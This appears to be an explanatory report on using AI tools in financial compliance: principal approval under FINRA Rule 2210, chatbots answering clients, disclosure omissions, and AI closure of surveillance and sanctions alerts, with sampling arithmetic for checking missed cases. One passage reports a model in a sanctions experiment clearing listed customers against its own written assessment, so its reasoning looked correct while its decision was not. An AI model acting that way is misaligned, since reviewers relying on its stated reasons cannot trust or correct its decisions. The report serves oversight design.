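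A registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The main exceptions are posts on interactive online forums and material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. A firm can supervise these as it does correspondence, with written procedures, staff training and follow-up checks, so nobody has to read every item before it goes out. Similar rules apply to institutional communications.

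A small change in the text or audience can make a communication need approval. In its answers to common questions about the rule, FINRA treats general commentary on the day's market as non-promotional. If the commentary adds that "our income fund is built for days like this", it promotes a product and needs approval. An email sent to ten different retail clients on each of three days reaches 30 people, so it is a retail communication even though each batch looks like correspondence. A tool that sorts drafts into these categories therefore determines which ones a principal sees before use.

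The firm must also record who approved a retail communication and when. If no principal approved it before use, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it.

### What advisers must do

Investment advisers follow the SEC's Marketing Rule, which has no equivalent of principal approval. It sets standards for the advertisement and leaves the adviser to decide who checks it. An advertisement that shows performance must include performance net of fees, according to *United States*, a note by the law firm K&L Gates. References to specific advice the adviser has given must be fair and balanced.

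Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff Publishes New Marketing Rule FAQs* (2026) explains two answers about the rule that SEC staff published on 15 January 2026. One concerns whether the adviser should deduct the fees it actually charged or a model fee. The staff said that no single method is always required, and that whether using actual fees is misleading depends on "all of the facts and circumstances of a specific advertisement" (quoted by McGuireWoods).

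A tool can't easily tell from an advertisement alone whether a return described as "net of fees" is misleading. Suppose a strategy earned 8% a year before fees, past clients paid 0.5% a year, and new clients will pay 1%. Over five years, $10,000 would have grown to about $14,360 after the old fee and $14,030 after the new one. An advertisement could truthfully describe either figure as "net of fees". To judge whether the higher figure misleads anyone, the tool needs to know what the people who see the advertisement will pay.

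The other answer concerns paid testimonials, which an adviser generally may not buy from someone it knows, or should know, is ineligible because of a disciplinary event in the last ten years. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling* (2026), SEC staff will not recommend enforcement over certain orders by self-regulatory bodies if specific conditions are met. A tool that reads only the testimonial cannot check any of this, because the text does not mention its author's disciplinary record.

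The rules for broker-dealers moved closer to those for advisers in October 2026, when the SEC approved an amendment to Rule 2210 that allows projected performance and targeted returns. According to Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026), a firm that uses a projection must have procedures to ensure that it suits the finances and goals of its intended audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of the projection's source.

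FINRA has yet to issue the notice announcing the amendment's implementation date, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. Until the amendment takes effect, Rule 2210 forbids these projections, and a checking tool should flag them. After that, whether a projection is acceptable will depend on who receives it as well as on its wording. A firm that is both a broker-dealer and an adviser also cannot assume that an advertisement satisfying the Marketing Rule satisfies Rule 2210.

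### One advertisement, four designs

Suppose a broker-dealer wants to advertise a mutual fund on its website. The draft reads: "9% a year over the past five years, and costs of just 0.40%. Investments can lose value." Every statement is true, but the draft omits that the fund's full costs are 0.90% and that the manager has agreed to waive the other 0.50% only until December.

Because the advertisement shows performance, it must also disclose the 0.90%. FINRA allows the lower figure beside it if the firm presents both fairly and explains whether the waiver is voluntary or contractual and how long it lasts. The draft includes none of this.

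In the first design, a tool writes the draft, perhaps from a fact sheet that features the 0.40%. A principal then compares the draft with the fee table in the prospectus and sends it back. This is lawful, and the tool only prepares the communication. However, the tool can produce more versions than the principal has time to read.

In the second design, the tool marks problem phrases and the principal still reads the whole advertisement. It might mark "just", which sounds like a sales pitch. It cannot mark the 0.90%, because the advertisement leaves that figure out. If the principal looks only at the marked phrases, she will delete one word and approve a misleading advertisement.

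In the third design, the tool passes clean items and sends only flagged ones to the principal. It finds a risk warning and no forbidden promises, so it passes the advertisement, which goes live. The tool decides every case it passes, even though the firm might describe it as a filter.

In the fourth design, the tool approves and publishes everything itself, and a person sees only a monthly report.

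| Design | What the principal sees before use | Inherent rating | Position under Rule 2210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The whole advertisement | Low | Lawful if she approves it |
| Marks phrases | The whole advertisement, with marks | Low | Lawful if she approves it |
| Passes clean items | Only the flagged advertisements | High | Unlawful for passed items that need approval |
| Approves and publishes | Nothing | High | Unlawful for all items that need approval |

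The ratings assume a serious consequence. A firm can lower a high rating by showing that a control stops most errors, but that would not make the third and fourth designs compliant. A principal must approve *each* retail communication, so these designs would break the rule even if the tool never made a mistake. Approving the tool or its settings does not meet this requirement.

Batch approval is more doubtful. Suppose the tool passes 60 advertisements and the principal approves them all with one click. The firm now has a record of who approved each one and when. But if she read none of them, the firm would struggle to show that her approval was the review the rule requires, or that its supervisory system was reasonably designed.

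Both designs can be lawful for material that is exempt from approval, such as general market commentary, if the firm supervises it properly afterwards. An investment adviser could also use them for advertisements without breaching an approval requirement, since the Marketing Rule has none. The tool would still be high-risk, and the adviser would still be responsible for what it published.

### FINRA's proposal to relax approval

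FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, proposes to let firms decide which retail communications need approval before use. Each firm would have to write risk-based procedures. The eight factors to consider include how complex the product is, who prepared the material, whether it shows performance, how the firm will distribute it, and past problems. If the procedures let some material go out unreviewed, the firm would also have to train staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence that it did so.

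AI is one reason for the proposal. Commenters told FINRA that mandatory approval does not fit well with extensive use of AI to review or approve communications. FINRA also points to the speed and volume of AI-generated material and the difficulty of telling which standard applies to it. For example, if a tool writes a slightly different message for each of 5,000 clients, it may be unclear whether the firm has sent one retail communication or 5,000 pieces of correspondence.

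The comment period closed on 11 September. Any change would need a separate filing and SEC approval, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review*. Corso (2026) reports in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators has urged FINRA to monitor firms' use of social media and AI more closely.

The proposal could make the third design lawful for many advertisements, but people would still have a role. Firms must file advertisements for mutual funds with FINRA within ten business days of first use, and FINRA intends to keep the rule that a principal must approve anything a firm files. For the advertisement above, a principal might therefore find the missing 0.90% up to two weeks after publication. If the page had 2,000 visits a day, it could have had 28,000 by then.

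Such a filter could let through more or fewer faults than full review, depending on how the principal uses the time she saves. Suppose a firm prepares 1,000 retail communications a year and 150 are faulty. A principal who reads them all and catches 60% of the faulty ones lets 60 go out. Suppose instead that a tool passes 600 items, 20 of them faulty, and the principal reads the other 400, which include the remaining 130 faulty items. If she still catches 60% of those, she misses 52, and with the 20 the tool passed, 72 faulty items go out. If the extra time lets her catch 80%, the total falls to 46. The filter does better than full review only if she catches more than about 69% of the faulty items she reads.

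### How well principals review now

FINRA's data give a rough idea of how many faults get past human approval. Its staff reviewed 177,399 retail communications that firms had to file between 2023 and 2025. They found faults in 10% of those filed after first use and 24% of those filed before it. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so principals should already have had a chance to catch these faults.

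The 24% comes mainly from new firms. FINRA identified 1,295 filings from firms in their first year, and 889 of them, or 69%, did not fully comply. Those 889 filings account for about four fifths of all the faulty communications filed before use.

The figures overstate how often principals miss something serious, because FINRA counts technical violations as well as substantive ones. They also cover only communications that firms had to file, so they may not be typical of other advertising. But the figures show that a tool trained to copy principals' past approvals would learn from some that FINRA's staff later rejected.

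Neither FINRA's July notice nor the content-review experiment in Germany shows whether an AI tool would do better or worse. In the notice, FINRA asked firms how they use AI to review or approve communications and requested supporting data, but it reported no error rates for such tools. The experiment tested how people respond to AI advice on illegal posts, not how often a model misses a fault in a fund advertisement.

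A large broker-dealer could measure this by running the tool on advertisements it has already filed, without giving it FINRA's review letters, and counting how many of the faults in the letters the tool found. Most firms have too few filings to do so. The median firm had eight over the three years, although the average was 299. At a 10% fault rate, a firm with eight filings would expect about one faulty advertisement, so it would have to write faulty test drafts or ask its vendor for results from other firms.

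### Chatbots that answer clients

A chatbot that answers clients directly decides what they read, and nobody checks its answers first. FINRA said in May 2024 that chatbot output may be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on its nature and how many people receive it. The firm must supervise the output under the rules for that category and is responsible for the content, as if an employee had written it. If the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also applies.

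Most chatbot answers go to one person and look like correspondence, which the firm can review after it is sent. Classification is harder when many clients receive the same answer. Suppose 40 retail clients ask about the income fund in one month and the chatbot gives each the same promotional paragraph. That paragraph has reached more than 25 retail investors, so the firm may have needed a principal's approval before the first client saw it. In its answer, FINRA does not say how to count near-identical replies.

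A cautious firm could have a principal approve a fixed set of answers and limit the chatbot to choosing among them. The principal would then have approved all the wording, but the chatbot could still pick the wrong answer. A client who asks "is my money safe in the income fund?" might receive an approved paragraph about insurance on cash deposits. Each sentence would be accurate, but the client could wrongly conclude that the insurance covers the fund.

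Reading a sample of the tool's answers after clients have received them measures the error rate but corrects few errors, as with cases that a tool closes. When a reviewer finds a wrong answer, the firm should therefore search the log for similar ones and write to everyone who received them.

Firms must keep many of the necessary records anyway. Covington notes that record-retention duties apply to chatbot output and that firms should monitor both prompts and answers.

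In a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission classed investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses and set stricter expectations for them. It expects licensed firms to validate the model and have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. Firms should also tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that the output may be wrong.

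If staff check a chatbot's answers before clients receive them, the chatbot recommends rather than decides. But checking 3,000 answers a day for a minute each would take 50 hours, so a firm would more likely let the chatbot answer factual questions and pass requests for advice to staff.

The step that separates factual questions from requests for advice needs its own tests. "Which of my funds should I sell first?" is clearly a request for advice, but "What happens if I sell the income fund?" could be a question about settlement dates or a request for advice from someone about to sell. The tests should include many questions like the second one, because a request for advice that is misclassified as factual gets an answer that no one has checked.

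### Facts that are missing from the text

FINRA Rule 2210 forbids firms to omit a material fact if the omission makes a communication misleading in context. Firms may link to further detail, but they cannot use a link to correct an advertisement that is misleading on its own.

Omissions are harder to review than false statements because a reviewer works from the text in front of her. She can check the 0.40% against a source, but she will notice that the 0.90% is missing only if she knows or suspects that the waiver exists. A language model has a similar limitation. It can compare an advertisement with a list of required items and report that the risk warning is missing, but it cannot report a side agreement that was not in its input.

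The problem is greater when a tool decides whether something needs disclosure at all. Suppose an adviser signs or renews 400 agreements a year with fund managers, brokers and other firms. Some create conflicts of interest that clients should know about, such as a payment for recommending a particular fund. A tool reads the agreements, picks out 12 and drafts a disclosure for each, and a lawyer reviews every draft.

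The procedure may describe this tool as preparing drafts for the lawyer, but the tool also filters the agreements. If three of the other 388 contain a conflict, the lawyer receives no draft about those three to question. Missing such a conflict is at least serious, so the tool gets a high rating even though the lawyer reads everything it writes.

A random sample is a weak check here. If the lawyer reads 50 of the 388 agreements, her sample has only about a 34% chance of including at least one of the three conflicts. She could improve her chances by choosing agreements that involve large payments or affiliated companies, though she would then learn less about the tool's overall error rate.

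It would be better to start from the firm's accounts. Someone lists everyone who paid the adviser during the year and writes next to each name the sentence in the disclosure document that covers the payment. If 40 firms paid and 37 have a sentence, the lawyer can fill each of the three blanks with a new disclosure or a reason why none is needed. This will miss benefits that never pass through the accounts, such as free travel or a promise of future business, so the firm still has to ask its staff about those.

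The same method works for fees. A reviewer can start with the fee schedule and look for each charge in the client document, instead of checking only the charges that appear there.

Firms should also test for omissions separately, which they can do by removing a necessary fact from a finished document and leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 false statements planted in draft disclosures, but only nine of 20 planted omissions. Her overall rate of 27 out of 40 looks tolerable, but her true rate for omissions could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%, so the firm should rely little on her review to catch them.

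Deciding whether to disclose an incident is difficult because the right answer can change as the firm learns more. Suppose a system failure exposes the account details of 40 clients. A tool checks the incident against the firm's reporting criteria, decides that the firm doesn't need to notify the regulator, and closes the case. Two days later, engineers discover that the failure affected 4,000 clients. The tool may have been right on the first day, but nobody will reconsider its decision unless the case is reopened when the count changes. A firm can require a person to confirm each "no disclosure" decision and set a date to check it again.

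Setting a tool to add a disclosure in every doubtful case reduces omissions, but a client reading a list of 60 possible conflicts may miss the two that would affect their decision. Under Rule 2210, a firm may put information in an advertisement's footnote only if that would not hinder an investor's understanding. A reviewer therefore has to judge how prominent a disclosure is as well as whether it is there. A tool that only searches for the 0.90% could pass the fund advertisement if the number appeared in a tiny footnote, even though most readers would still remember the 0.40%.

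## Surveillance alerts

A surveillance team sees only a small part of the activity it is responsible for. Fixed rules have long selected that part, and AI tools are starting to replace them. Raymond Chan of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, said in 2026 that AI now sometimes makes decisions rather than only assisting. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports his warning that the HKMA will never accept a bank blaming a machine for a failure in its controls.

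### From record to report

Surveillance of messages, trades and payments follows the same five steps. The last column shows how much a tool usually decides at each one.

| Step | Messages | Trades | Payments | Tool's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Emails, chats, recorded calls | Orders, cancellations and trades from each exchange | Transfers, cash, paper checks | Filters |
| Raise an alert | A suspicious phrase or a high score | Large orders cancelled just before they fill | Repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 | Filters |
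| Rank | By score | By effect on the price | By the customer's risk | Filters, if the team never reaches the end of the queue |
| Close or escalate | A joke, or a move to a private phone | Ordinary hedging, or manipulation | A busy shop, or no visible business | Decides, if no person reads the alert |
| Report | To the firm's investigators or a regulator | To a regulator | To the government's financial intelligence unit | Prepares |

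For payments, the last step is reporting suspicious transactions, which is a legal duty. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports, sets out the US rule in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank. A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts. A tool that wrongly closes an alert can therefore stop the bank from filing a required report.

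A tool can change the outcome at each step. If speech recognition garbles a phone call in Cantonese, later searches have nothing to match. A ranking tool can leave an alert at the bottom of the queue until the money has left the account. Even a tool that only drafts the final report can leave out the most important fact. In May 2020, TD Bank's branch staff told its investigators that two customers were "working together" to deposit cash at several branches. According to FinCEN, the bank's report to the authorities did not explain this clearly or name both as subjects. People made that mistake, but a drafting tool could make it too. In HKMA trials, generative AI cut the time to prepare such reports by 30% to 80%, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, but that figure does not show whether the reports were complete.

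### What never becomes an alert

In 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that its trade surveillance system had been missing data. According to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2024), billions of order messages from one exchange never reached the system between 2014 and 2021. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that traded through the bank. JPMorgan checked some data feeds for completeness every quarter, but it exempted those that came directly from an exchange because it assumed they were a "golden source" and needed no testing.

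The OCC (2024) found gaps on at least 30 trading venues and fined JP Morgan $250 million. The Federal Reserve added about $98.2 million (Markets Media, 2024), and the CFTC imposed $200 million, half of which the bank could offset with its payments to the other two regulators. Lambert (2024) notes in *JP Morgan Fined for Trading Platform Surveillance Gaps* that neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve cited misconduct or direct harm to customers. This is only mildly reassuring, because surveillance could not have detected manipulation in orders it never received.

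Staff at TD Bank knew about many of the gaps in its monitoring. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking anti-money-laundering laws, and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank added no new monitoring rules from 2014 to 2022. It left 92% of its transactions unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* explains that this percentage refers to the number of transactions. The unmonitored transactions made up 74% of the total value, or about $18.3 trillion, and included lower-risk payments. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts.

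Some payments counted as monitored under rules they rarely triggered. According to FinCEN, TD Bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to rules written for wire transfers. One rule raised an alert only if an account received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 within five business days. Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules, although its customers made about 300 million Zelle payments between 2017 and 2023.

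Managers also limited coverage to avoid extra alerts. When the bank reviewed its list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase false alerts. Staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. Adding all the missing countries to the rules for cash machines would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%. TD Bank neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond the facts in its plea agreements.

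The failures in both cases were in data feeds, fixed rules and budgets rather than AI, but they limit what any tool later in the process can do. Even a perfect review of TD Bank's alerts would have missed any suspicious payments that no rule examined.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* shows the same pattern in a small experiment with language models. The experiment used 1,200 invented customers who were on a sanctions list, many with respelled names. The name-matching software raised no alert for 83 of them, including 31% of those whose Arabic names were spelled the Turkish way, so the models never reviewed these customers. Each of the three models then wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the remaining 1,117. A bank that tested only the models would have overlooked more than three quarters of the misses.

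A firm should therefore rate the choice of what to monitor as a filter, even when a person makes it with a spreadsheet. It can compare the number of orders in its surveillance system with the exchange's count, and send a test message through every chat platform to check that it reaches the system. It should also record why it leaves anything out. TD Bank told a regulator that it had not monitored domestic electronic transfers because it considered them low-risk, but it could not find any document that recorded that reason.

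### How many misses a sample can find

Suppose a firm has 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are true cases. A tool closes 8,000, including five true cases, and leaves 2,000 for people to read. The tool is correct on 99.94% of the alerts it closes, but it misses 5% of the true cases.

The firm reads a random 300 of the 8,000 closed alerts. Each of the five missed cases has a 3.75% chance of being in the sample and a 96.25% chance of being left out. The chance that all five are left out is about 0.9625⁵, or 83%, so the firm has about a 17% chance of finding any of them.

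To raise that chance to 95%, it needs a sample size *n* for which

(1 − *n* / 8,000)⁵ = 0.05.

This gives a sample of about 3,600 alerts, or 45% of all closures. (The general sampling formula gives about 4,800 because it assumes the sample is a small part of the total.) At two minutes an alert, reading the sample would take the firm 120 hours, nearly half the time the tool had saved. On average, the firm would still find only about two of the five missed cases. If the reader recognises only 70% of the true cases she opens, the sample must grow to about 5,150 alerts.

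Finding no missed cases in a sample of 300 is also weak evidence that the tool is safe. The tool missed five cases, but the firm does not know this, and the sample would not rule out nearly 80 missed cases.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the firm knows where they are. Suppose the firm adds 100 disguised copies of past cases to the stream and the tool closes five. The tool's true closure rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The firm learns more from these 100 files than from reading 300 closures, but only about kinds of misconduct it already knows. For example, the planted messages won't contain a new code word that traders have started using.

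Targeted samples help when the firm has some idea where the tool fails. Suppose 600 of the 8,000 closures involve customers with at least two earlier alerts, and three of the five missed cases are among them. If the firm reads half of the 600, it has about an 88% chance of finding at least one missed case, compared with 17% for the same number of alerts chosen at random. But if it targets the wrong group, it may find nothing, so it still needs the random sample to catch unexpected failures.

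EU law may also come to require human checks on alert closures. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* cites the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from 10 July 2027, which requires "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions such as refusing or keeping a customer. It is unclear whether clearing an alert counts as such a decision. If it does, reading a small sample afterwards may not meet the requirement.

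### Accuracy without answers

A real firm would not know about the five missed cases. It would know only that people read 2,000 alerts and confirmed 95. If they recognised every true case, 4.75% of the alerts the tool passed on were true. But the firm could not work out what share of all true cases the tool kept, because its records would be the same whether the tool closed five true cases and kept 95% of them, or closed 95 and kept 50%.

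Firms tend to measure surveillance systems by the results they can see. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes a bank that adjusted its rules each year using the number of alerts, the number of productive cases and the share that led to a report. These figures help find rules that waste time, but they all come from alerts that somebody examined. TD Bank's early adjustments also focused on false alerts and how many alerts led to reports. A 2017 internal validation recommended that the bank also pay attention to capturing true cases.

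The gap in the records matters more when a firm uses them to train a model. AI monitoring systems usually draw on previous alerts and the results of their review, according to HKMA (2024). Suppose last year's reviewers handled 10,000 alerts, of which 100 were true cases. They found 80 and closed the other 20 as harmless, all of which involved small payments through a phone app. The records label 80 alerts suspicious and 9,920 harmless, and a model trained on them will tend to treat small app payments as harmless.

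Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the fault. A model that closes the 20 missed cases gets a perfect score for detection, because it keeps all 80 that carry the right label. A better model that escalates those 20 cases appears to raise 20 false alarms, so the firm might well choose the worse model.

Language models can repeat past mistakes even without training on them. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a system in which a model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each alert. The model can consult earlier cases and their outcomes. If reviewers wrongly dismissed similar alerts in the past, the model could use those decisions as precedents for dismissing the next one.

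Once a tool closes alerts on its own, the alerts it closes can enter next year's training data as harmless cases. To prevent this, a firm can label those alerts "unknown" unless a person has investigated them, and send a small random share of all alerts to full investigation, whatever score the tool gives them.

Reports from outside the system provide another check. If branch staff refer 40 accounts that turn out to be suspicious, and the monitoring system had raised alerts on only ten, then the system catches about a quarter of the kind of activity that branch staff notice. At TD Bank, an employee's referral in 2021 led an investigator to accounts with signs of human trafficking. No automated alert had flagged the activity.

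### What tests of AI tools have found

Researchers can avoid missing answers by constructing the cases themselves. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* did this with customers, and *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) did it with the names and addresses of organisations. There is less evidence from real banks. It includes the month-long trial of a tool for finding money mules in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, and a 2020 test at Norway's DNB Bank that *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes.

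| Test | Data | Effect on workload | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* | 12,200 synthetic customers | Models cleared 88% to 99.6% of the innocent customers who had an alert | 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed customers who had an alert |
| Allen and Hatfield | 2,756 constructed pairs | 92% fewer false matches than the best name-matching software | Fewer than the software: the models' detection rate was 11% higher in relative terms |
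| *Detection, Attribution, Narration* | Live alerts, one month | Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month | Unknown |
| DNB Bank | The bank's own cases | 51% fewer manual reviews | About 20% |

The sanctions test did not show that the models were nearly as safe as a fixed rule. Under a limit set in advance, a model could miss at most two percentage points more of the listed customers than the rule did. All three models passed at first, but the rule's misses all came from 21 test customers with faulty dates of birth. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and none of the models met the limit.

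One model also cleared customers against its own assessment. It did this in 17 of its 24 misses after that correction, usually after noting that the name was a variant and the date of birth was compatible. A reviewer who read only the reasons would have seen a correct analysis. A simple program could catch this fault by comparing each assessment with the decision.

Allen and Hatfield's results are encouraging for name matching, but half of the name pairs they tested were true matches, while nearly all real alerts are false. The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than the conventional software. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using simple matching for clear cases and language models only for uncertain ones.

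A tool can look much better in a test than it would in practice if the test has a higher share of true cases. In *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), one model flagged 60% of suspicious accounts and 15% of innocent ones in synthetic data. Half of its alerts were right because 20% of the accounts were suspicious. If only 1% were suspicious, about 4% of its alerts would be right at the same rates.

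Summary scores can also hide the number of missed cases. Torres and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.62 for escalations on synthetic data. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of true cases flagged. A tool could score 0.62 by finding every true case with 55% of its alerts being false, or by raising no false alarms but missing 55% of true cases. A compliance team would much prefer the first. *ReguSim* (2026) tested language models on 900 simulated trading records. The best model scored 83.5% on spoofing (placing orders only to cancel them) and 73.4% on wash trading (trades with the same party on both sides). Another model found more true cases but raised more false alarms.

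The money-mule trial gives some evidence that AI can find cases that older rules miss. The number of alerts worth pursuing rose from roughly 129 to 269 a month, if the reported percentages apply to the reported monthly totals. But the trial counted only accounts that the tool flagged, so it doesn't show how many mules the tool missed.

Supervisors' evidence covers more firms but gives less detail. The EU's banking authority, the EBA, keeps a database of serious failures in controls against money laundering. In more than half of the submissions, improper use of compliance technology appeared to be at least partly to blame (EBA, 2025). The EBA cites a lack of in-house expertise, poor governance and weak oversight. Compliance technology includes more than AI, so the finding is better evidence of how firms introduce tools than of how well the models work.

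Vendors report better results. SymphonyAI's *Financial Guide to AI for Sanctions Screening* cites a case study with 91.8% fewer false positives and "100% true positive retention". A buyer should ask how many true cases there were and who had identified them. If reviewers had confirmed 20 and missed five, a tool that kept the 20 and closed the five would still score 100%. Even if reviewers had missed none, 20 cases is a small sample, and the true retention rate could plausibly be as low as about 84%.

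In CeFPro's *Why AI Approval Is Becoming the Defining Challenge for Model Risk Teams* (2026), James Burgess of Behavox, which also sells surveillance software, suggests a useful demand for such meetings: "Show me what happens when this goes wrong - and how we know."

### People miss cases too

Many teams can't read every alert carefully, so it would be unfair to compare these tools with a team that does. In 2018, TD Bank had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review, and fewer than 60% met its benchmarks for timely detection. It hired contractors, whose work its staff called "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". An investigations manager told branch employees to stop sending reports about certain customers for six months because an investigation was already under way. Those customers belonged to a network that put more than $400 million through the bank.

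False alerts cause much of the pressure on analysts. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts from rule-based systems are false. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which rules raise about 533,000 alerts a day. No team could read that many, so analysts would pick some arbitrarily, which would bias the cases they found.

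The firm should therefore compare the tool with what its own people achieve without it. In the example with 10,000 alerts, suppose people read them all and find 80 of the 100 true cases. With the tool, they read 2,000 alerts that contain 95 true cases. If they still find 80% of those, they find 76, four fewer than before. The tool improves the result only if they find more than about 84%. That seems achievable, since they have five times as long for each alert, and research on rare targets suggests people find a larger share of true cases when those cases are more common. If the team could read only half of the 10,000 in time, it would find about 40 cases without the tool, and the tool would be clearly better.

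None of the tests in the table compared an AI tool with analysts handling the same alerts. The baseline was fixed rules in the sanctions study and name-matching software in Allen and Hatfield. A firm can make the comparison itself by giving the same planted cases to its reviewers and to the tool.

If closing alerts cost less, firms could also monitor more. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes the hope that false positives "become cheap if a human never has to read them". TD Bank's managers would then have had less reason to reject new rules over the alerts those rules would raise.

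The sanctions experiment, which used synthetic customers, gives some support for this. Adding a second method of name matching raised 1,560 more alerts and caught 22 more listed customers, which cut the number missed at screening from 83 to 61. The models then wrongly cleared 19 to 26 of the listed customers that the wider screen had caught, bringing the total missed to between 80 and 87. That is about the same as the 83 that analysts would have missed with the narrower screen, even if they had made no mistakes. A firm that uses the tool only to cut staff, without widening its monitoring, takes on the tool's misses without gaining the extra coverage.
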